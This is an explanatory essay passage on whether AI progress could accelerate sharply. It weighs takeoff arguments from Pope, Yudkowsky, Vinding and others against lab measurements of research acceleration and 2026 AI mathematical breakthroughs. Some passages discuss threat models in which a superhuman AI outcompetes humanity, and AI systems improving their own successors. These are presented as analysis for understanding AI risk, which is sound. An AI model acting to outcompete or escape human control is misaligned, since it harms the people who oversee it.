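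Pope doubted that AI could advance far in a new field without new experiments. Byrnes called this nonsense, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same number of measurements, and nobody has properly analysed many published results. They can both be right, since a scientist with good judgement learns more from each experiment but may still need measurements that nobody has made.

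### Long reasoning and agents that keep notes

Pope and Mowshowitz were writing in 2023, when a chatbot usually answered at once. Since 2025, developers have commonly trained models to reason at length before answering and have run agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many hours. Pope had described the basic method of such training in his reply to Mowshowitz:

1. A model produces many attempts at a problem.
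2. A checker scores them. It might run a program, verify a proof or ask a person.
3. The developer trains the model on the attempts that scored well.
4. The improved model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The method works best in chess, mathematics and programming, where the checker makes few mistakes. Pope warned that in other areas the scores eventually stop matching real quality, and further training stops helping.

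This kind of training looks more like evolution than the kind Pope had in mind. Suppose a model writes 100,000 words of reasoning and the checker returns only a pass or a fail. All that reasoning leads to one small correction, just as a lifetime of learning leads to slightly more or fewer offspring. Pope doubted that nested learning with a gap of several orders of magnitude could be efficient, and cited an experiment in which the inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one. A gap of 100,000 would be far larger, though still about 12,000 times smaller than the gap he calculated for brains. A developer can narrow the gap in training by grading each step of the reasoning or by saving the best attempts as training data.

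AI agents can lose what they learn on the job. Kulveit pointed out that if someone explained a new idea to GPT-4 and then opened a new conversation, the model retained nothing of it. Another critic of Pope said that a person can use a new theorem as soon as a colleague explains it, while a model needed many training examples before it could use one freely. Others replied that people also forget most of what they hear only once. An agent that writes notes for later agents avoids part of this loss, and its notes are a simple form of culture.

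How much progress such notes could bring depends on how much of what AI systems learn is now lost. If a company uses as much computing to run a model as to train it, then saving everything the model works out while running would at most double the computing that contributes to lasting knowledge. Even if running the model took a hundred times as much computing as training it, the gain would be a thousand times smaller than the one Pope calculated for human culture. Computing is a crude measure, though, because a model may learn more from an hour of solving a new problem than from an hour of reading old text.

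Long reasoning and persistent agents therefore weaken Pope's premise that AI training involves no comparable waste, but they do not reverse it. Developers can see the waste and are already reducing it gradually, which makes a single enormous jump in capability less likely.

### Feedback that hominins never had

Pope thought AI systems might cause very fast progress by doing AI research, and that progress would speed up noticeably once they contributed more than people did. Nothing in human evolution worked like this, because people could not redesign their own brains. Mowshowitz thought the two cases were more alike, since AI systems that train other AI systems resemble people who work out better ways to teach. Pope expected a smaller jump than the one culture produced, but Mowshowitz thought it would be sharp enough if AI far surpassed human ability within a few years.

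Yudkowsky explains the feedback using *k*, which in a nuclear reactor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In AI research, *k* would be the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. Suppose that better AI tools raise the ability of the next system by 10 per cent. If *k* is 0.6, that gain leads to another of 6 per cent, then 3.6, and the total levels off at 25 per cent. If *k* is 1, every round adds as much as the one before, and if *k* is greater than 1, each round adds more than the last.

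Delays also affect how fast growth happens. In the first reactor, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same *k* and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offers the reactor as an illustration, and it is not evidence about AI, but AI research has delays too. The Chinese news site Huxiu notes in *AI Has Begun to "Improve Itself". Are We Really Finished?* (2026) that training a large model takes months and building a data centre takes years.

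A government could deliberately lengthen the delay. Huxiu reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a US law barring companies from using a newly trained breakthrough model for further AI research for 60 to 90 days. If each round of improvement would otherwise take six months, such a rule would make it a third to a half longer without changing how much it achieved.

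### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has published two sets of figures on how its researchers use AI, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of two to four hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Agents' working time for each hour of human work | less than 1 hour (before June) | 3.1 hours (mid-August) |
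| Daily AI use by the median researcher, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (November report) |

The task lengths are the time a person would need. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

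An agent with October's success rate of 46 per cent saves less than 46 per cent of a person's time, because the person must also check its attempts. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the person does the whole task. The average time is then 0.5 + (0.54 × 3), or about 2.1 hours, so the work goes 1.4 times as fast. At March's success rate, the average would be 2.8 hours, hardly faster than working alone. Doubling the success rate can therefore make a large practical difference. But if checking took an hour and a half, using the agent would waste time even at October's rate.

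Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, and they probably hold back some they expect to go badly. In the September report, OpenAI says that researchers delegated longer and more difficult work as the year went on, which would make the real improvement larger than the success rates suggest. For that report, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

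Some of the September evidence depends less on such judgements. Researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the company's main technical support channels. Attendance fell at several teams' advice sessions, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since records began in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, which would have led researchers to run more experiments even without agents. The report says overall progress is unlikely to rise as fast as these measures. High-level planning was still only a tiny part of what the agents produced.

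### A steady index at Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's code, but the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

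Huxiu reports that by September AI had made 91.3 per cent of the code changes, but only 11.9 per cent of the requests to merge new code counted as fully autonomous. Even those could involve one or two rounds of human instructions. The other 88.1 per cent included both work that needed a few short corrections and work in which a person rewrote central parts. People were therefore still involved in most changes, but the figures do not measure how much time they spent on each one.

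On 29 November the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) summarises an interview in which he called self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. AI systems were helping to design new models, adjust their settings, produce training data and find bugs. He did not claim that the process ran without people.

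The two statements are compatible if AI became much more useful to the lab during the autumn, or if its help kept the work from slowing. But Faisal's account of the interview includes no estimate of how much longer the work would have taken without AI. The four Gemini 4 models came out between 13 October and 18 November, each with a different balance of speed and depth, but releasing several versions close together does not prove that the underlying research went faster. The October report is better evidence because it measured results and its conclusion was less flattering to the company.

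### From faster tasks to faster progress

A lab can automate most of its coding and still improve its models at much the same rate. Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *m* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*m*)

times faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times faster | Overall gain if that share takes no time |
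|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The formula uses a share of time, so DeepMind's figure of 91.3 per cent, which is a share of code changes, can't go straight into it. Researchers also spend time choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. The law assumes that these steps stay the same, which is too pessimistic if AI can choose experiments well enough that a lab needs fewer of them.

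Progress may also get harder. In a January report on AI and science, OpenAI (2026) cited an estimate that improving computer chips at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, agents could be doing much useful work at DeepMind while its index rises no faster than before. But an 18-fold increase over about fifty years is only 6 per cent a year, whereas OpenAI's agents went from doing less than one hour of work per human hour to more than three within a few months. Unless AI research is getting harder much faster than chip design did, an extra hour of agent work must contribute far less than an hour of a researcher's, or something other than labour must be limiting progress.

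Yudkowsky observes that the number of scientists has grown enormously while the rate of real progress has stayed roughly constant. If this is because problems have become harder, or because each discovery has to wait for the one before, millions of AI researchers would run into the same limits. But he gives more weight to the faults of human institutions. Scientists spend decades in education, communicate slowly by speech and writing, and sometimes resist a new idea until they retire. AI systems could avoid some of these problems, because a company can copy a trained model with everything it has learned.

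The best test would compare similar research teams with and without AI, but accurate experiments like this are very hard to run. OpenAI accidentally came close to running a different test. In August it restricted work on its most advanced class of models for security reasons, and within a week the computing power used for them in the kind of training it analysed fell by 59 per cent. Researchers quickly moved other projects onto the free machines, making up for about 85 per cent of the fall, so they evidently had experiments waiting for computers. As long as experiments are waiting, agents will add little by thinking of more, but could add a great deal by picking better ones.

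## AI systems and the range of human ability

Fast progress in AI would matter much less if it stalled at the level of the best people. On any task, the human range is the span from a weak human performer to the best one. The headroom inference is that ability can rise well past the top of this range. For most of the debate, people could test this only on a few board games. There is now better evidence, because in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that everyone who tried had failed to solve.

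### Why people may be far from the limit

As Bostrom argued, the first species able to build a civilisation is probably only just clever enough to do so. He adds that humans filled this niche "because we got there first", not because they were especially well suited to it. This is a good reason to think humans are near the minimum intelligence needed to build a civilisation, but the highest possible intelligence could still be close to that minimum.

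Selection also never favoured science as such, so the ability to do mathematics must be a by-product of other skills. A by-product is unlikely to be as good as something designed for the job, which is why a pocket calculator is much better than a person at arithmetic. The argument is weaker for skills that selection probably did favour, such as persuading people or judging their motives, because humans could be much nearer a limit there.

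The slowness of neurons suggests that AI could also surpass humans in speed of thought. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplement explains the calculation in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times, a ratio of ten million. Even if imitating one firing took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

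This calculation covers only steps that must happen one after another. To match a brain, a computer also needs enough parts to do the work of 86 billion neurons running at the same time, and a way to move data between those parts quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody knows how much computation determines whether a neuron fires. The figure of 10,000 is therefore a claim about what physics allows and doesn't show how fast a particular AI system thinks.

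Brains are weak at long chains of steps. Neurons fire about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. Yudkowsky imagines people talking without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, which would add up to about a trillion remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 could carry out a hundred times as many steps in a day, though each step would be far simpler than a remark.

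Thinking faster does not necessarily mean thinking better. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and asks whether anyone inside a simulated society would notice if everything in it sped up equally. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter from Bostrom's book, distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass ours: by doing what people do but faster, by consisting of many minds working together, or by doing things that people cannot do in practice. The slowness of neurons is strong evidence that the first is possible, but provides little evidence about the third.

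Yudkowsky and Soares think an advantage in one or two respects might be enough for an AI to outcompete humanity. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that even an AI about as clever as a moderate human genius would do so, because it could think faster, work without breaks and copy itself almost instantly, whereas a new human adult takes about twenty years to produce.

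*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* accepts that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises for ever, that AI may meet bottlenecks and plateaus, and that more intelligence will not always bring more power. It argues that there is no reason to expect these obstacles just above the level of the best humans, since many human limits come from biology. This position is easier to defend than unlimited growth, and it leaves those who disagree to explain why a limit would fall there, which several people have tried to do.

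### Can people already understand everything?

One explanation comes from computer science. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with endless paper and patience could likewise carry out every step of a superhuman AI's computation. On this view, humans have already crossed the only boundary that matters, as in Egan's novel, and a better mind could only be faster or have more memory.

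What people have understood so far gives this view some support. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding points out that any educated person can learn about the history of life, the motions of the planets and the physical limits on computers, while no chimpanzee can. He quotes Hanson, who rejected the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have sciences of the mind that apply to many possible minds, including ones more capable than their own. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who imagines a civilisation turning all the matter around a star into a computer. People today could calculate how much computing it could do and how long its messages would take to reach other stars.

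Yudkowsky replies that working through the steps is different from understanding them. If someone who cannot learn linear algebra spent an eternity simulating the mathematician John von Neumann on paper, the simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person would not. An immortal mouse could also work through the steps, and nobody thinks mice can understand everything.

Yudkowsky is right that being able to imitate any computation does not guarantee useful insight. A narrower version of Vinding's point still holds, because people can know general facts about a mind they could never match. A beginner at chess can know all the rules, and know that a strong program will win, without being able to find its moves.

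In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), James Miles argues that evolution limits how intelligent a species can become. Once people could share concepts, he says, they began to live in large groups held together by culture, and natural selection stopped favouring greater intelligence. He thinks the same would happen to any intelligent species, so aliens should be about as clever as we are. His premise is too strong, since ancient DNA shows that selection on humans continued after farming began. Even if he is right, the limit applies only to minds that evolve naturally, because someone training an AI system can keep selecting for ability after natural selection would have stopped doing so.

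### Gains that can happen only once

In his main argument, Vinding describes two steps from nothing to something that separate people from chimpanzees: symbolic language, which made theories possible, and technology that each generation improves. A species can go from having no physics to having physics only once. Later theories may predict the planets' motions better, but that improvement is tiny compared with the original step.

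He adds that both steps happened mostly between early humans and people today, through culture, while individual brains stayed much the same. The archaeological record supports this. A human brain achieves little in isolation, so comparing one human with one chimpanzee exaggerates what a better brain does by itself. If so, we should not expect an improvement to a single AI system to repeat the whole human advantage over chimpanzees.

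Yudkowsky had considered a similar argument and worked through several rounds of objections to it. The main difficulty is that sharing a little knowledge may bring most of the benefit. This could happen if a civilisation's success depends on the most thinking that any one member can draw on, counting their own plus some share of everyone else's.

| Members | Share of others' thinking each can use | Thinking available to each, in lifetimes |
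|---|---|---|
| 100 million | none | 1 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 100 million | 99% | 99 million |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

In a group of a hundred million, going from sharing nothing to sharing 1 per cent multiplies the total by a million, while going from 1 to 99 per cent multiplies it by only 99. A thousand members who share a little have a larger total than a hundred million who share nothing, but even a thousand who share perfectly have a smaller total than a hundred million who share 1 per cent. If humans already share a little, a small group of AI systems with perfect communication might gain much less from it than humans gained over apes.

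Yudkowsky answers that the first step cannot be all that matters, because the printing press and the industrial revolution seem to have brought larger returns than speech or writing did. The example also assumes a fixed number of members, but AI developers can make more copies of a system whenever they have the computers to run them. And 99 times the present human total would still be a large result.

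People combine their thinking poorly. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against the rest of the world. More than 50,000 people took part, about 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several young experts advised them. The world team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky took this as evidence of how much is lost when people can share ideas only through words. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the world team's discussions, and conceded that this substantially weakened the evidence.

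He grants that hominins have probably crossed real thresholds. He is less willing to believe that such a young species is 99 per cent of the way across one, rather than 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent, and he strongly doubts that it has already crossed every important threshold. People cannot add new hardware to their brains, rewrite their own mental methods or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error, but an AI system might do all three.

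These are plausible candidates for further thresholds, but Yudkowsky cannot show that crossing them would bring gains as large as language did. He says himself that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains. Vinding, in turn, cannot show that no such gains remain, because every great advance looks unrepeatable afterwards. Someone in the eleventh century could have called writing unrepeatable without foreseeing computers. Vinding's case against one AI system suddenly overtaking the world is much stronger than his case against a distant ceiling, because a large society of AI systems could have collective power too.

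### Crossing the human range

Yudkowsky has also argued that the range of human ability is narrow. As the blog Slate Star Codex explains his view, the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny by almost any objective measure, such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution required, although people picture it as about as large as the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. On this view, a steadily improving AI system should pass from ordinary to brilliant very quickly.

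Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts, a research group, tested this by measuring how long AI took to cross the human range on particular tasks. The results are in four reports from 2020: *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The ImageNet test gives a program five guesses at what a picture shows.

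| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | beginner, about 1956 | better than the best human, 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | beginner, 1957 | better than the best human, 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | beginner, before 1987 | better than the best human, 2017 | over 30 |
| Recognising pictures | untrained person, about 2012 | trained person, about 2015 | 3 |

For chess, AI Impacts uses an end date of 2006, when a program's rating exceeded that of every human. It did not use 1997, when the program Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one match does not make a program the better player overall. For Go, an end date of 2017 is well supported. The program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May of that year, and by October a newer version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten him.

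The start dates are less reliable, and AI Impacts could not trace the source of the 1957 chess rating. The length of each crossing also depended on effort as well as difficulty, since few people worked on early chess programs and their computers were extremely slow. Even so, three crossings took thirty years or more, which is hard to reconcile with a very narrow human range, at least in board games.

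Chess also allows a comparison between progress below and above the best human. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results. Someone rated *d* points below an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The beginner should score about one point in 160,000 games against him. The best program of 2020 had a rating of 3558, so Carlsen at his peak should score about two points in a hundred games against it.

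The ratings of chess programs rose from 800 to 2902 between 1957 and 2006, or about 43 points a year. They rose another 656 points by 2020, or about 47 points a year, so progress did not slow as programs passed the best humans. Ratings of programs and people are only roughly comparable, but a ceiling near the human level would still have been obvious.

Vinding draws a different lesson from chess. He cites estimates that perfect play would have a rating of about 3600, some 700 points above Carlsen. A complete beginner, rated 300, is more than 2,500 points below Carlsen. The human range in chess would then be over three times as wide as the space above it, which is a problem for the view that Einstein and an average person are almost equally intelligent.

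A limit on chess ratings may come from the game itself, though AI Impacts knew of no definite upper limit. If perfect play leads to a draw, a player who rarely makes a mistake can draw with a perfect opponent, however intelligent that opponent is. In draughts, a program achieved perfect play in 2007, only 13 years after programs had overtaken people, and no amount of intelligence can improve on perfect play. Designing a drug or running a company has no known equivalent.

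### Six problems, 42 points

AI progressed much faster in competition mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, no AI system had reached gold-medal standard before the 2025 contest. On a similar American contest that year, the best general-purpose models could solve two of the six problems.

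| Year | AI result | Human contestants |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google solved four problems, a silver-medal score | |
| 2025 | OpenAI scored 35 points, a gold-medal score | About 10% won gold, and five scored 42 |
| 2026 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42 points | Seven of 666 scored 42 |

SpaceDaily (2025) reports that Google's system needed two to three days of computing in 2024. The next year OpenAI's model worked within the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded each proof. For 2026, InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and that the organisers graded the companies' solutions. Xiaohongshu said that it had banned human help.

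AI therefore went from silver to a perfect score in two years. This covers only the upper part of the human range, because everyone at the Olympiad is exceptional. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, describes progress across a wider range of problems, measured by how long top human solvers take on each one. AI progressed from school problems that take them about six seconds to a harder set that takes about one minute, then to another that takes about ten minutes, and then to Olympiad problems that take about 100 minutes.

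The contrast with chess suggests that the time needed to cross the human range depends heavily on the task, the method and the resources, but it provides no general figure for forecasts. Once a system scores 42 out of 42, the Olympiad cannot measure any ability beyond that level, so mathematicians have had to turn to problems with no known answer.

### Problems nobody had solved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite somewhere in a finite time. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI published a proof that blow-up can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it.

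If all the agents worked throughout, their total was 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The result is therefore evidence of what a very large, fast team can do, not of how clever each agent was. It fits well with Vinding's emphasis on collective power, but also with Yudkowsky's emphasis on copying, since nobody can assemble 10,000 expert mathematicians for four days.

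Live Science also describes a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents did not find the method entirely by themselves. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reports that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force. AI helped them a great deal, and a computer can check this proof too.

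The other famous result concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets each of *n* unknowns to true or false. These choices must satisfy at least one of the three alternatives in every condition on a list. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method must take at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst cases, for some fixed *c* above zero. Faster methods could make *c* smaller, but the exponent would always grow in proportion to *n*.

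In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), using a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. According to Anthropic, one of its internal models found the core of that method with no human input.

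Those simpler proofs are relevant to the claim that people can understand anything. AI was the first to refute the hypothesis, but within days specialists understood the refutation well enough to simplify it. People might stop being able to understand AI's discoveries if the proofs become too long or too strange for anyone to simplify.

People checked AI's answers to other old problems in different ways. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. This means that no short recipe of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for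 any square table of numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have versions in the proof assistant Lean.

The result on the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, needed the least checking. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a blind search. With a computer-checked proof, someone must still confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, but this is much less work than reading the whole proof.

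AI also fails on many problems. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made progress on roughly 9 per cent. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error. Because people had not solved these problems, 9 per cent is a better result than it would be on an exam.

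Together the results show that human level is not a ceiling for AI in mathematics and theoretical computer science, because AI has already gone beyond what the best people had achieved. However, both fields suit AI unusually well, because a system can try an enormous number of ideas and a checker can reject the bad ones.

### Judging what is worth doing

Researchers must also decide which problems and methods are worth pursuing, often long before anyone can check the outcome. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests AI models on this judgement with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model picks the better proposal in each pair, and its score is how often it agrees with experts. The best model scored 60 per cent, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people.

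Guessing would get 46 pairs right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.8. The best model's score of 60 per cent is about 55 pairs, or 1.9 standard deviations above that average, so it may have had only slight judgement of this kind. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two scored close to chance, and one did worse. These results give no sign of improvement during months when AI was making historic discoveries in mathematics, though there were too few pairs to prove that models had become worse judges.

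The test cannot show whether a model has better judgement than the experts. A model earns points for agreeing with them, so it would lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. People score only 77 per cent, which suggests that experts often disagree about these proposals. A fairer test of superhuman judgement would carry out both projects in each pair and see which one worked, but that would be slow and expensive.

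AI can do well in the same field when it can measure success. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could try a method, see its score and try again, which isn't possible with a written proposal.

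There is therefore no single level of human ability for AI to reach. AI has passed everyone on some tasks but trails ordinary professionals on others, and human strengths are a poor guide to which tasks it will do well. A mathematician who had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis would almost certainly have good judgement about what to work on next, but an AI that had done so might not. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this unevenness by defining superhuman AI as AI that is clearly better overall than the most competent people across a wide range of difficult tasks, though it may still lose at a few. They use "superintelligence" for an AI that no person or group could compete with in any practically important area.

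### From better thinking to more power

These results don't show how much further ability can rise. Some problems get harder so quickly that extra effort brings very little. If performance grows with the logarithm of computing, each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount, so a ten-thousandfold increase adds only four times as much as a tenfold one. Yudkowsky calls an extreme version of this the "intelligence fizzle", in which engineers can build minds as good as von Neumann's, but millions of them accomplish only slightly more than one because the easy discoveries have already been made.

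He rejects it partly because hominins became far more capable without an enormous increase in brain size. The history of science is less encouraging. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reports counting important advances from four published lists and finding that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The reader blames poor organisation, which AI might avoid. A physicist replies that the easy experiments have been done. The first work on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, required little more than making some and attaching wires, and it won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless layers with great precision. Better minds might still find new fields where easy experiments remain.

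Even a great intellectual advance may bring little practical power. A method that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be faster than existing ones on extremely large problems, but it could still be slower on any problem that a company wants to solve. *The Power of Intelligence* questions the common assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power, since it would still have to obey the laws of physics.

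The physical world also limits how fast many fields can progress. Yudkowsky observes that astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, so doubling their speed of thought would mostly leave them waiting. But many other laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which suggests that researchers, not equipment, limit their progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development, which needs slow experiments. The fields in which AI has most surpassed people are therefore among those the physical world limits least.

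Yudkowsky and Soares reply that small advantages have often let one group dominate another, and give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. But the Spanish had no better brains than the people they conquered. They had different technology and organisation, and local allies and epidemics helped them. The example shows that modest differences can lead to great power, but it supports Vinding's account of where human power comes from at least as well as it supports theirs.

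In 2013 Yudkowsky thought it plausible that if an AI could predict protein structures by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) would follow very soon. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold began to predict many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Biologists now use its predictions widely, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This is only a partial test of his view, because he had in mind an AI that could also plan experiments and design factories, which AlphaFold could not do.
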